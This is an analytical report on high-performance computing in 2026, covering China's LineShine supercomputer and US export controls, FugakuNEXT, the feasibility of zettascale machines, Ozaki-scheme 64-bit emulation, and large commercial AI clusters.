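Dongarra, who inspected the machine in Shenzhen, says in World Trade Scanner's *China’s LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race* that its designers have not disclosed which company manufactured the chips or what production technology it used. More specific claims about either are inferences, some better supported than others.

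Huawei probably helped design the LX2. Morgan (2026), in *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*, states this as fact and presumes that Huawei's chip division, HiSilicon, did the work. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* says that the designer is unknown and that Jon Peddie Research attributed the chip to Huawei.

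Circumstantial evidence also points to Huawei. The project's first phase linked 100 Huawei Kunpeng servers, according to PC Gamer's *China's upcoming all-CPU supercomputer plans to add an extra 47,000 processors*. Scientists using the finished machine also rely on Huawei software. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) lists Huawei's mathematical library, and *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026) lists its compiler. Such software could run on another firm's chip, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

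The processor uses a foreign instruction set (the basic commands a chip understands), licensed by Arm, a British company under Japanese control.

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker, most likely makes LineShine's processors, using a 7-nanometre-class process. Tom's Hardware infers this by elimination, because export controls deny China access to both Taiwan's TSMC and the most advanced lithography machines. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise says that the Chinese firms able to make advanced AI chips are "basically just" SMIC. But the argument by elimination depends on the controls having worked, so it is not evidence that they did.

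If SMIC made the LX2, it probably used imported equipment for at least the most precise steps, though this is also a guess. McGuire (2025) testified to Congress that the controls on such equipment have significant gaps because key American allies are exempt from the rules that apply outside the United States.

The memory may be foreign too. LineShine needs about 363,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, eight per processor, and nobody has named the supplier. CSIS notes that Chinese firms could buy this memory in massive volumes until the United States restricted it in December 2024, more than a year after LineShine's development began. A stockpile from that period is a plausible source, though no public evidence confirms it.

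### The exascale machines China did not list

Chinese computers often led the TOP500 between 2010 and 2017. Sunway TaihuLight, the last of them to lead, scored 0.093 exaflop/s. Chinese results later stopped appearing, but accounts differ on when. Tom's Hardware says the fastest systems disappeared around 2021, while a Reuters report in The Standard, *China beats US with worlds fastest supercomputer* (2026), gives 2023. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese researchers told Dongarra that they were not allowed to submit results, which he understood as a way to avoid American attention.

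The evidence is strongest for Sunway OceanLight, TaihuLight's successor. Morgan places it in Qingdao, credits it with 41.93 million cores and 1.22 exaflop/s on HPL, and reports a rumour that it was running by March 2021. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a study of steel in nuclear reactors, used a computer it calls New Sunway, with 107,520 nodes and a 64-bit peak of 1.5 exaflop/s. Each node has one processor with six groups of 65 cores. That also makes 41.93 million cores in total, so the two names almost certainly refer to one machine. The paper does not confirm the HPL score or the starting date.

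The same researchers also used Tianhe-3, which the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) built. Morgan reports that a first version in Guangzhou reached 1.3 exaflop/s on HPL in late 2021 and that the full system reached perhaps 1.57 by December 2023, with a peak of about 2.05. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* gives a peak of only 1.6 exaflop/s. An exascale-class Tianhe-3 almost certainly exists, but its exact speed is uncertain.

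A third unlisted machine, the "China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer", has attracted less notice. *Breaking the Training Barrier* describes tests on the system, which has 5,632 nodes with eight GPU-type accelerators each, and calls it exascale.

If the March 2021 date is right, China had an exascale machine more than a year before Frontier. That machine, OceanLight, used an old 14-nanometre process and three times as many cores as LineShine. The lack of Chinese exascale machines on the TOP500 in those years was therefore weak evidence about China's computing capacity.

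LineShine's designers told Dongarra that they had built the machine without government funding and so felt free to submit it. This is a surprising claim about a national supercomputing centre, and no published accounts support it. Addison Snell, a supercomputing analyst quoted in The Standard, was surprised that the machine was submitted but not by its speed. ServerNews reported that in November China Telecom also entered a new, far smaller system with Chinese processors and accelerators.

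### The American listings and their reasons

Suppliers need a licence to send specified goods to organisations on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. The restrictions also cover some foreign-made products that contain American technology. The department added Chinese supercomputing organisations to the list in several rounds.

| Date | Main additions | Reason the US government gave |
|---|---|---|
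| February 2015 | NUDT and the centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | Use of the Tianhe machines in "nuclear explosive activities" |
| June 2019 | The supercomputer maker Sugon, the chip designer Higon and its affiliates, and an institute in Wuxi | Military uses of high-performance computing |
| April 2021 | The centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip organisations | Support for the military, its modernisation or weapons of mass destruction |
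| June 2023 | A company linked to the Shanghai Supercomputer Centre | |

The Federal Register notice (2015) is the most specific. It says that NUDT used American processors and circuit boards to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and that the US government believed the machines had a role in nuclear weapons work. For the 2019 round, the law firm Winston & Strawn's summary, *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List*, mentions nuclear weapons, encryption and missile defence. Cao reported the Shanghai addition in *New US sanctions against 31 Chinese entities put supercomputing under the spotlight*.

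The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center" as another name for the Shenzhen centre, and TOP500 credits an organisation of that name with building LineShine. The listing imposed a licence requirement on every item subject to US export rules, with a presumption that the government would refuse. The notice attributes the military activities to the seven new entries as a group and does not specify what the Shenzhen centre had done.

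An unnamed Commerce Department official said that some of the listed centres supported a Chinese military institute that breaks codes, according to *Biden administration slaps export controls on Chinese firms*, a news report preserved in a forum post. This evidence is weak, and it does not link code-breaking to Shenzhen or to any exascale machine.

### Did the controls fail?

Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency, argues that sanctions forced Chinese engineers to redesign the whole machine and so became "a catalyst for innovation". Dongarra also says, in World Trade Scanner, that the restrictions led China to invest in technology that now matches the best American systems. The controls did not stop China from reaching exascale in 64-bit computing. The organisation that built LineShine, the fastest listed computer in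 the world, had already been on the Entity List for two years when development began.

It is harder to show that American export controls slowed China's progress. OceanLight's HPL speed was 13 times TaihuLight's, while LineShine's, five years later, is only 1.8 times OceanLight's. But American progress slowed as well, and El Capitan is only a third faster than Frontier. OceanLight also predates the broader American chip controls of October 2022, so its speed is not evidence of whether those controls worked.

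Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy specialist at the University of California, dismisses the ranking. He told Reuters that China wants to persuade the world that controls are useless "by hoping we ignore the details", chiefly that LineShine lacks advanced AI chips. In Techstrong.it's *China Defies U.S. Sanctions to Reclaim Supercomputing Crown With CPU-Only LineShine*, analyst David Harold agrees that China has closed the gap less in AI than in science.

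LineShine is weak evidence for the gap, though they may be right about it. Its designers chose a chip with strong 64-bit arithmetic, which would do poorly at AI training wherever it was made. Restricted NVIDIA chips have also reached China despite the controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that these chips draw more than 1.5 gigawatts in total, about 35 times LineShine's power use.

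Goodrich also calls CPUs a "loophole" and wants stronger controls on their export and manufacture for China. An export ban would not have stopped a processor that China designed and made itself. Manufacturing controls would matter only if the LX2 depended on foreign factories, tools or memory.

Examining an LX2 under a microscope would reveal the manufacturing process and might identify the memory supplier, which could settle part of the argument. If the memory came from a foreign stockpile, China might struggle to build many more such machines, and the controls would have been slow to take effect rather than ineffective. The project's original schedule would show whether the controls caused delays.

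The manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work, is the most useful missing number. LineShine contains 90,720 large pieces of processor silicon. If most of the pieces made for it worked, the controls added little to its cost, but if most were faulty, LineShine used several times as much of China's scarce advanced chipmaking capacity as it would have with a high yield. That capacity could otherwise have produced AI chips.

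## FugakuNEXT and the feasibility of a zettascale machine

RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that runs Fugaku in Kobe, is developing a successor called FugakuNEXT. Fujitsu is designing the overall system and its CPUs, and NVIDIA is designing the GPUs, which will be the first used in a Japanese flagship supercomputer. When RIKEN (2025) announced the partnership, it expected FugakuNEXT to start operating around 2030 and to become the world's first "Zetta-scale" supercomputer for science.

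"Zetta" here refers to 8-bit arithmetic. RIKEN's figure is more than 600 exaflop/s, or 0.6 zettaflop/s, so the label is rounded up even though the figure is a "sparse" count, which includes skipped operations. *理化学研究所、富士通およびNVIDIAとの国際連携による「富岳NEXT」開発体制を始動* ("RIKEN, Fujitsu and NVIDIA launch joint development of FugakuNEXT") (Kondo [近藤], 2025) lists the specifications that RIKEN used to choose its partners. The FugakuNEXT speeds and bandwidth in this table are for its GPUs, which supply nearly all of the total.

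| Measure | Fugaku | FugakuNEXT target |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 158,976 | at least 3,400 |
| 64-bit peak, exaflop/s | 0.537 | at least 2.6 |
| 16-bit peak, exaflop/s | 2.15 | at least 150 |
| 8-bit peak, exaflop/s | not listed | at least 300 |
| Memory bandwidth, petabytes a second | 163 | at least 800 |
| Power, megawatts | about 30 | at most 40 |

FugakuNEXT's peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic is not quite settled. Kondo's table puts it at 5.7 times Fugaku's peak or more, but 2.6 exaflop/s from the GPUs and 0.048 from the CPUs add up to only 4.9 times that peak. The ratio would be 5.7 if the GPUs supplied 3.0 exaflop/s, the figure Matsuoka (2025) listed two months later in *The Convergence of HPC AI and Quantum*. With either figure, the machine would be more than 300 times too slow to count as zettascale in 64-bit arithmetic.

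FugakuNEXT's 64-bit peak would be about the same as those of El Capitan and LineShine, which will be several years old by then. The improvement is in memory bandwidth, which would be more than three times El Capitan's. That is enough to read one 64-bit number for every 26 operations at peak speed, compared with one for every 95 on El Capitan. Fugaku has the same ratio as FugakuNEXT, and its HPCG speed is an unusually high share of its HPL speed. RIKEN seems to want the simulations that already run well on Fugaku to keep running well on its successor.

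RIKEN's *Basic Design Technical Report for the New Flagship System "FugakuNEXT"* (2026) keeps the 40-megawatt limit and uses "zetta" only for peak AI speed. AI programs should sustain at least 50 exaflop/s. RIKEN plans to choose the GPU memory by the end of 2026, the GPU's arithmetic units by mid-2027 and the networks by December 2027.

FugakuNEXT's target for 64-bit vector speed could be hard to meet. With 3,400 nodes and four GPUs in each, the machine would have 13,600 GPUs, and each would need to reach about 191 teraflop/s. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU reaches 33. To meet the target, NVIDIA would have to reverse its recent trend in 64-bit speed, put far more silicon in each GPU or supply many more of them. Rubin can emulate 64-bit arithmetic at 200 teraflop/s, but only for matrix multiplication, and RIKEN's specification is for vector arithmetic.

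Ji (冀, 2026), in *E级超算比拼回归“价值”本位* ("Exascale rivalry returns to 'value'"), reports a performance target of a hundred times Fugaku and still gives 2030 as the starting date. The hundredfold figure is an upper limit for application speed. Matsuoka (2025), in *RIKEN launches international initiative with Fujitsu and NVIDIA for "FugakuNEXT" development*, attributes up to 6 times to hardware and up to 20 times to software. Hardware contributed more than software in the move from the K computer to Fugaku, with gains of about 40 times and 3 times respectively.

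The largest software gain, 10 to 20 times, would come from neural networks that imitate part of a simulation. These networks are fast but reliable only for cases similar to their training data, much like the adjusted formulas in weapons programs. An application can run a hundred times faster this way without performing a hundred times as much arithmetic.

Notebookcheck gives a development budget of about ¥110 billion, or $740 million. That is close to what El Capitan cost.

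### The power for 10^21 operations a second

The electricity needed for a true zettascale machine is a simple division:

power = speed / efficiency

El Capitan performs 60.94 billion 64-bit operations a second per watt on HPL. At that efficiency, a machine performing 10^21 operations a second would draw 16.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors. KAIROS, a small French machine that leads the Green500, TOP500's efficiency ranking, performs 73.28 billion operations a second per watt. At that efficiency, the draw would be 13.6 gigawatts.

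Proposals for zettascale machines assume much better chips. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, projected 2,140 gigaflop/s per watt in a 2023 conference talk, assuming that efficiency would keep doubling every 2.2 years. A team at NUDT, the Chinese university behind the Tianhe machines, proposed 10,000 in 2018. The years in the last column of the table follow from AMD's rate, starting from KAIROS at the end of 2026:

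years needed = 2.2 × log2(target efficiency / 73.28)

| Efficiency, gigaflop/s per watt | Basis | Power for 10^21 FP64 operations a second | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.94 | El Capitan | 16.4 gigawatts | already reached |
| 73.28 | KAIROS | 13.6 gigawatts | already reached |
| 1,000 | What a one-gigawatt site would need | 1 gigawatt | 2035 |
| 2,140 | AMD's projection | 0.47 gigawatts | 2037 |
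| 10,000 | NUDT's proposal | 0.1 gigawatts | 2042 |

A machine within FugakuNEXT's 40-megawatt limit would need 25,000 gigaflop/s per watt and would have to wait until about 2045.

These dates are probably too early, because efficiency no longer doubles every 2.2 years. *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* (Matsuoka, Domke and colleagues, 2023) gives the speed and power of the first machine to pass each thousandfold milestone. ASCI Red reached a teraflop/s in 1997 using 0.85 megawatts, Roadrunner reached a petaflop/s in 2008 using 2.35 megawatts, and Frontier passed an exaflop/s in 2022 using 21.1 megawatts. Efficiency therefore doubled every 1.3 years from 1997 to 2008 and every two years from 2008 to 2022.

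JUPITER, the most efficient of the five exascale machines, arrived three years after Frontier and reaches about 63 gigaflop/s per watt, only 21 percent more than Frontier's first result. LineShine, the newest, is no more efficient than Frontier was in 2022. If the doubling time for efficiency has stretched to ten years, machines would not reach AMD's figure until about 2075.

A few machines are weak evidence of a permanent slowdown. RIKEN blames slower progress in chip manufacturing, but chipmakers have also chosen to devote transistors to low-precision arithmetic. AMD's MI430X, a chip due in 2027 with strong 64-bit hardware, should help separate the two causes. A large jump in its 64-bit efficiency would mean that progress had stalled mostly because customers wanted low-precision performance instead.

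### Forecasts and the 2008 exascale study

Several forecasters have named a year for zettascale. The third column gives the efficiency each forecast requires, where it includes a power figure.

| Forecast | Year and power | Efficiency needed, gigaflop/s per watt | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2021 | 2027 | not given | Fastest listed machine is 455 times too slow |
| NUDT, 2018 | 2035, 100 megawatts | 10,000 | Needs a doubling every 1.3 years |
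| Matsuoka and colleagues, 2023 | 2037, 200 megawatts | 5,000 | Needs a doubling every 1.8 years |

Intel's forecast has a year left but has effectively failed. Matsuoka and colleagues describe a later version of the claim, in which performance would double every year and reach a zettaflop/s by 2032 using 50 to 100 megawatts. Four doublings from Frontier's 1.1 exaflop/s would have given 17.6 exaflop/s by 2026, eight times LineShine's score.

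It is too early to judge the other two dates. NUDT's date requires efficiency to improve for nine straight years as fast as it did before 2008. The 2037 forecast requires a pace slightly faster than AMD's 2.2-year pace and much faster than that of the past few years. The paper that made this forecast called it "more realistic, yet optimistic", and it now looks more optimistic than realistic.

They also explained how much power the alternative would need. Reaching a zettaflop/s in 100 megawatts would require 125 times the efficiency of Frontier at its theoretical peak. An industry roadmap projected roughly a fivefold gain by 2034. Builders could make up the remaining factor of 25 with more transistors and more nodes, but the machine would then draw about 2.5 gigawatts.

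One of their forecasts has already come true at low precision, several years early. They used "zettaop" for a computer with a theoretical peak of 10^21 operations a second at any precision, and expected one drawing 50 megawatts in 2032. NVIDIA's B300 chip does about 10^16 4-bit operations a second, not counting those skipped through sparsity, so 100,000 chips reach 10^21. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, and Oracle now sells cluster capacity under the name Zettascale10. However, NVIDIA's Rubin installation would use about 70 megawatts per zettaop, rather than the forecast 50. Bitcoin miners also make on the order of 10^21 guesses a second, using chips that do no floating-point arithmetic.

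The last thousandfold step was also forecast in detail, in a 2008 exascale study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, by a group led by Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame. The study's goal was one exaflop/s in about 20 megawatts by 2015. The group identified four main obstacles, which were power, memory, the huge number of simultaneous operations that programs would have to manage, and failing parts. Its most ambitious design, using the technology the group expected in 2015, still needed 67 megawatts.

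Frontier used about 19 megawatts per exaflop/s in 2022, so engineers met the power goal, but seven years late. The study's date was too early, and it also overestimated the power that would eventually be needed, partly because GPUs greatly improved efficiency. The 13.6 gigawatts that a zettascale machine would need today could therefore fall too. But the switch to GPUs could happen only once, and manufacturers now optimise them for AI. A zettascale builder would need a similarly large improvement from another source.

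### Memory, failures, cost and physical limits

Moving data would still be a problem even if arithmetic became very efficient. A machine that did 10^21 operations a second with 100 megawatts could use only 0.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, including its share of the energy used by everything else in the building. Reading one bit from today's fast stacked memory takes roughly 4 picojoules, so reading a 64-bit number takes about 250. The processors would have to use each number 2,500 times to bring the energy for reading down to 0.1 picojoules per operation. Programs that work on sparse matrices cannot reuse numbers that often, although HPL can.

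If a zettascale machine instead kept El Capitan's ratio of memory bandwidth to computing speed, it would read about 130 exabytes a second, and the reading alone would take more than 4 gigawatts at today's energy per bit. Matsuoka and colleagues warned that without radically better memory and networks, data movement might limit even HPL, and faster arithmetic would then not improve performance. They saw some hope in optical links and in memory stacked directly on the processor, because shorter or optical paths use less energy per bit.

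The network has a similar problem. NUDT proposed nodes of 10 petaflop/s, each with a 1.6-terabit-per-second link. LineShine's nodes already have links of that speed but perform only 0.12 petaflop/s, so each operation on the proposed machine would have about one eighty-third of the network capacity that it has on LineShine.

A machine with more parts fails more often: if each part fails on average every T hours, a machine with N parts has a failure about every T/N hours. El Capitan has 44,544 main chips, and 553 copies of it, enough for a zettaflop/s on HPL, would have 24.6 million. If failures interrupted a full-machine job on one El Capitan once a day, they would interrupt a job on the combined machine about every two and a half minutes. Saving El Capitan's memory to its faster storage layer takes about four minutes, so a job could fail repeatedly before it saved any progress.

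Building fewer, faster nodes would make stoppages much less frequent. NUDT's design would need 100,000 nodes, about nine times as many as El Capitan has. If each node were as reliable as El Capitan's in the same example, the machine would stop every 2.7 hours, which is tolerable. Reliability therefore depends on the same progress in chips as power consumption does.

Even a rich state could not afford to reach zettascale by duplicating El Capitan. At El Capitan's price, 553 copies would cost about $330 billion, and their electricity would cost more than $14 billion a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Electricity for a machine with AMD's projected efficiency would cost about $410 million a year. AI companies can raise close to $330 billion, but they spend their money on low-precision chips because their work needs them.

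Present chip technology might also reach a physical limit before it achieves NUDT's figure. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu added up the minimum energy that conventional transistors use in switching, in charging the wires between them and through leakage. They estimated a limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 340 times the peak efficiency of NVIDIA's 100-megawatt Rubin installation.

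Their estimate has to be converted for 64-bit work, because a 64-bit multiplication involves about 700 times as many single-digit products as a 4-bit one. Dividing by 700 gives a limit of about 6,700 gigaflop/s per watt, or 150 megawatts for a zettaflop/s. Conventional transistors could therefore reach AMD's figure of 2,140 but would fall slightly short of NUDT's 10,000, though both the estimate and the conversion are too rough to settle a difference that small. They suggest that a true zettascale machine is physically possible with familiar technology at a few hundred megawatts, and that a 40-megawatt one probably needs a different technology.

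### How the Ozaki scheme builds 64-bit products

Low-precision arithmetic has improved so much faster than 64-bit arithmetic that it may be worth using for 64-bit work. The Ozaki scheme, named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki, has two main versions. Both replace one high-precision matrix multiplication with several low-precision ones and combine the results.

The first resembles long multiplication. It splits every number into short slices, such as 2.3 into 2 and 0.3, multiplies each slice of one matrix by each slice of the other, and adds up the results with the right scaling. Full 64-bit accuracy can take seven or eight slices per matrix, so the number of low-precision multiplications may approach 64, although the program can skip products too small to affect the answer.

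The second version, Ozaki scheme II, needs far fewer. *Improved Scaling for Fast Mode of Ozaki Scheme II* (Kawakami and Takahashi, 2026) describes it in four steps. Each entry in a matrix product comes from multiplying one row by one column, so a row (2.3, 1.4) and a column (3.1, 2.7) are enough to show how the scheme works. The correct answer is 2.3 × 3.1 + 1.4 × 2.7 = 10.91.

1. Choose several small whole numbers, called moduli, that share no common factors. Here 9, 11 and 13 will do. Their product is 1,287.
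2. Scale the inputs to whole numbers. Multiplying by 10 turns the row into (23, 14) and the column into (31, 27).
3. For each modulus, replace every input by its remainder after division, then multiply and add. For 9, the row becomes (5, 5) and the column (4, 0), and the sum is 20, which leaves a remainder of 2. The same procedure gives 2 for 11 and 12 for 13. Only one whole number from 0 to 1,286 has these three remainders, namely 1,091.
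4. Undo the scaling. Dividing 1,091 by 100 gives 10.91.

The Chinese remainder theorem, a result from number theory, guarantees that exactly one such number exists in step 3. None of the multiplications involved a number larger than 12, although the answer has four digits.

Real programs use moduli just small enough for 8-bit arithmetic and scale by powers of two, which a computer can undo without error. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 bits of precision. The product of two has up to 106, and adding thousands of products takes a dozen or so more. Sixteen moduli of nearly 8 bits each cover about 125 bits, so full accuracy takes 15 or 16 of them. The chip performs one low-precision matrix multiplication for each modulus, and these multiplications take most of the time when the matrices are large. The 32-bit counters that hold the sums can overflow after about 131,000 terms, so the program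 splits longer sums into blocks.

Rounding occurs mainly in step 2, where the program cuts off any digits left after the scaling. All the numbers in a row share one scaling factor, so if a row contains both very large and very small values, the factor that keeps the large ones in range makes the small ones lose most of their digits.

Kawakami and Takahashi found a related flaw in a faster variant of the scheme. Multiplying a whole matrix by a constant should not affect the relative accuracy of the result, but in this variant it could reduce accuracy or even make step 3 return the wrong number. They corrected the formula without slowing the computation. Such problems can be fixed, but a laboratory that certifies weapons or aircraft would have to look for them in every program it converts.

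The scheme speeds up chips with weak 64-bit circuits more than chips with strong ones. For NVIDIA's GH200, which still has fast 64-bit circuits, Kawakami and Takahashi cite a best result of 80.2 teraflop/s with the scheme and 60.9 without it.

### The 2026 dispute over native 64-bit hardware

Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs RIKEN's computing centre, would like to extend the method far beyond ordinary matrix multiplication. In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, Matsuoka (2026) argues that 8-bit matrix arithmetic can do most of the computation in the main types of matrix-based scientific program. Ozaki scheme II can use FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, in place of 8-bit whole numbers.

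NVIDIA's B300 has a native 64-bit speed of only about 1.3 teraflop/s. A simple heat or airflow simulation does about half an operation for each byte it reads, so the chip's memory, which delivers 8 terabytes a second, could support 4 teraflop/s. Such programs are normally limited by memory speed, but on the B300 they are limited by 64-bit arithmetic, while the chip's low-precision units are unused.

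Matsuoka's remedy is to read each 64-bit number once, convert it to remainders on the chip, do the multiplications there and write back only the finished result. Emulation then adds no memory traffic. As long as the low-precision units finish before the next data arrive, the program runs as fast as the memory allows. Matsuoka calculates that emulated matrix multiplication could reach at most 135 teraflop/s on the B300 and 473 on Rubin.

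The paper's claim is narrower than its title. It depends on stated conditions about storage, accuracy and overlapping steps, and a small amount of other arithmetic remains. Three-dimensional Fourier transforms, which many physics programs use, would run 4.9 to 6.7 times slower than the B300's memory allows, unless NVIDIA changed the hardware. Operations on large square matrices would reach only about half the calculated limit. NVIDIA engineers who reviewed an earlier version noted that it omitted the work of converting numbers to remainders. Once Matsuoka included this work, the native 64-bit circuits were again faster at multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector, at least with present software.

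Engineers at AMD reached nearly the opposite conclusion in November. In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) measured 47 configurations of eleven applications and benchmarks and found that 64-bit matrix multiplication is not dominant in ten of the eleven. They estimate that emulation suits less than 10 percent of supercomputing work.

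They also measured the scheme itself on three GPUs. This table gives results for square matrices of 32,768 rows, with enough moduli for full or nearly full accuracy.

| GPU | Native 64-bit, teraflop/s | Best emulated, teraflop/s | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 66 | 134 | 2.0 times |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36 | 127 | 3.5 times |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 1.1 | 74 | 67 times |

The GB300 gains so much mostly because its native arithmetic is very slow. Its emulated speed is only about twice the native speed of the B200, and just over half of Matsuoka's limit for the B300, the GPU inside a GB300. On small matrices, the scheme was often slower than native arithmetic. With 1,024 rows, for example, the AMD chip ran at a sixth of its native speed. Emulation also took up to three times as much memory, so a chip can't hold as large a problem.

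The accuracy results were mixed. The emulated products matched native ones in accuracy, even for matrices that are very sensitive to small errors. They were also identical to the last digit on all three GPUs, while native results differed slightly from chip to chip, so emulation would make it easier to repeat a calculation exactly on another machine. In another test, Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied the columns of one matrix by various powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers. This leaves the true product unchanged, and the native result stayed the same too. The emulated result became less accurate and was badly wrong when the powers covered a wide range, as expected from the shared scaling in step 2.

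The 10 percent figure is less well supported than these measurements. It rests on one application in eleven, or 9 percent, and the one that suits emulation is evidently AMD's version of HPL, which is itself a benchmark. The list also includes HPCG and a test of memory speed. It was not a survey of how laboratories spend their computing time, and it omits quantum chemistry, where matrix multiplication is important. The real share could be well above or below 10 percent.

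Both papers agree that shrinking the 64-bit circuits makes arithmetic, rather than memory, the limit on some programs' speed. AMD's team calculates that this would happen to about 50 of 131 measured pieces of code on Rubin. The papers disagree about whether programmers can turn that code into matrix multiplications and keep the conversion on the chip. Dongarra's report of faster grid programs on LineShine is some evidence that programmers can do the first, but LineShine has native 64-bit matrix units and needs no conversion. AMD tested only the multiplication of complete matrices, and Matsuoka's faster versions of the other programs exist mainly as calculations. On present evidence, emulation is a good replacement for native hardware in large matrix multiplications, but it is unproven for most simulations.

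Each side has products to sell or decisions to defend. AMD's paper recommends investment in chips like the company's MI430X. It also criticises AMD's MI455X, an AI chip with only 5 teraflop/s of native 64-bit speed, which makes it more credible than if it had only attacked a competitor. RIKEN has chosen NVIDIA to design FugakuNEXT's GPUs, is counting on the Ozaki scheme for part of the hundredfold speedup, and develops the software that AMD used in its tests. NVIDIA benefits if laboratories accept chips designed for AI. Matsuoka plans to publish measurements in a third part, and AMD's team intends to compare native and emulated arithmetic on the MI430X in 2027.

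Even if emulation fully succeeded, it would not be enough for zettascale. NVIDIA's Rubin installation uses 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. At the advertised 200 teraflop/s of emulated matrix speed, that is 80 gigaflop/s per watt, barely better than KAIROS. A zettaflop/s would then require five million GPUs and 12.5 gigawatts. At Matsuoka's upper limit of 473 teraflop/s, it would still require more than two million GPUs and 5.3 gigawatts.

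## Commercial AI clusters and who owns them

In October 2025 the cloud company Oracle announced Zettascale10, a cluster with a peak speed of up to 16 zettaflop/s. Oracle (2025) planned to connect as many as 800,000 NVIDIA GPUs and to open the cluster to customers in the second half of 2026. heise's *Zettascale10*, a German trade report, explains that Oracle reached this figure by adding up the chips' 4-bit speeds, at 20 petaflop/s each. In 64-bit arithmetic the cluster would reach 32 exaflop/s with perfect scaling, 500 times less than the announced peak.

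Even 32 exaflop/s is a high estimate, because it implies 40 teraflop/s per chip. That is about right for NVIDIA's B200 but thirty times too high for the newer B300, and Oracle's first site probably uses both. If all 800,000 GPUs were B300s and did not emulate 64-bit arithmetic, their combined 64-bit peak would be about 1 exaflop/s, less than El Capitan's. The 4-bit figure is also inflated, because it counts skipped operations. Without those, the full cluster would reach about 4 zettaflop/s in 8-bit arithmetic.

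Between three-eighths and half of the announced cluster was running at the start of December 2026. The flagship site, in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts 50,000 GPUs in each, citing the builder, Crusoe. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight to its customer, OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two started around 1 November, based on how long an earlier building took. A machine-written news item, DoNews' *Oracle完成OpenAI合作所需租金筹集，Abilene园区已投入GPT-6训练* ("Oracle completes lease funding for OpenAI partnership, Abilene campus already in use for GPT-6 training"), reports that Oracle still called the campus nearly complete on 20 November. These sources support a conservative count of 300,000 GPUs and a likely count of 400,000.

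Oracle designed the cluster for tightly coupled work. All its buildings fit within a two-kilometre radius, so a signal crosses the campus in about 20 microseconds at most. Each GPU's network card connects to several separate networks and switches traffic to another when one has a problem, so a fault doesn't have to stall a training run or force a restart. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on an Oracle cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026), an NVIDIA press release carried by 24/7 Wall St. About two of the campus's buildings hold that many GPUs. At 40 percent of its 8-bit peak, the whole campus could repeat the run in about two weeks.

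### Sites above 10^21 operations a second

Clusters contain different chips, so Epoch AI converts them all to H100-equivalents. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes, it divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by that of NVIDIA's H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^15 of these operations a second, so the number needed for 8-bit zettascale is

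10^21 / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 505,000

At least five sites exceed it, all in the United States. The capacity and power figures below come from Epoch AI. The power column only covers computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent.

| Site | Chip owner | Users | H100-equivalents | 8-bit peak, zettaflop/s | Power, megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 2.9 | 1,246 |
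| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 2.0 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1.6 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 1.5 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI | 769,000 | 1.5 | 636 |

Amazon's Madison Mega Site may be a sixth, since Epoch projected in June that it would reach about 510,000 H100-equivalents in September. In 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed on these chips, only Colossus 2 and, barely, Abilene exceed 10^21 operations per second. El Capitan's peak 8-bit speed matches that of about 44,000 H100s, or 3 percent of Colossus 2's.

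A site in this table may be several separate computers. Epoch counts buildings as one data centre if they are less than about 10 kilometres apart and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them. The network matters only for tightly coupled work such as a training run.

The list may also be incomplete. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the sites Epoch was tracking in July held about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing. A site as large as Abilene would be hard to hide from satellites, but analysts could miss it if they didn't know where to look.

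### Colossus 2 and Huawei's Horinger site

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the campus Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

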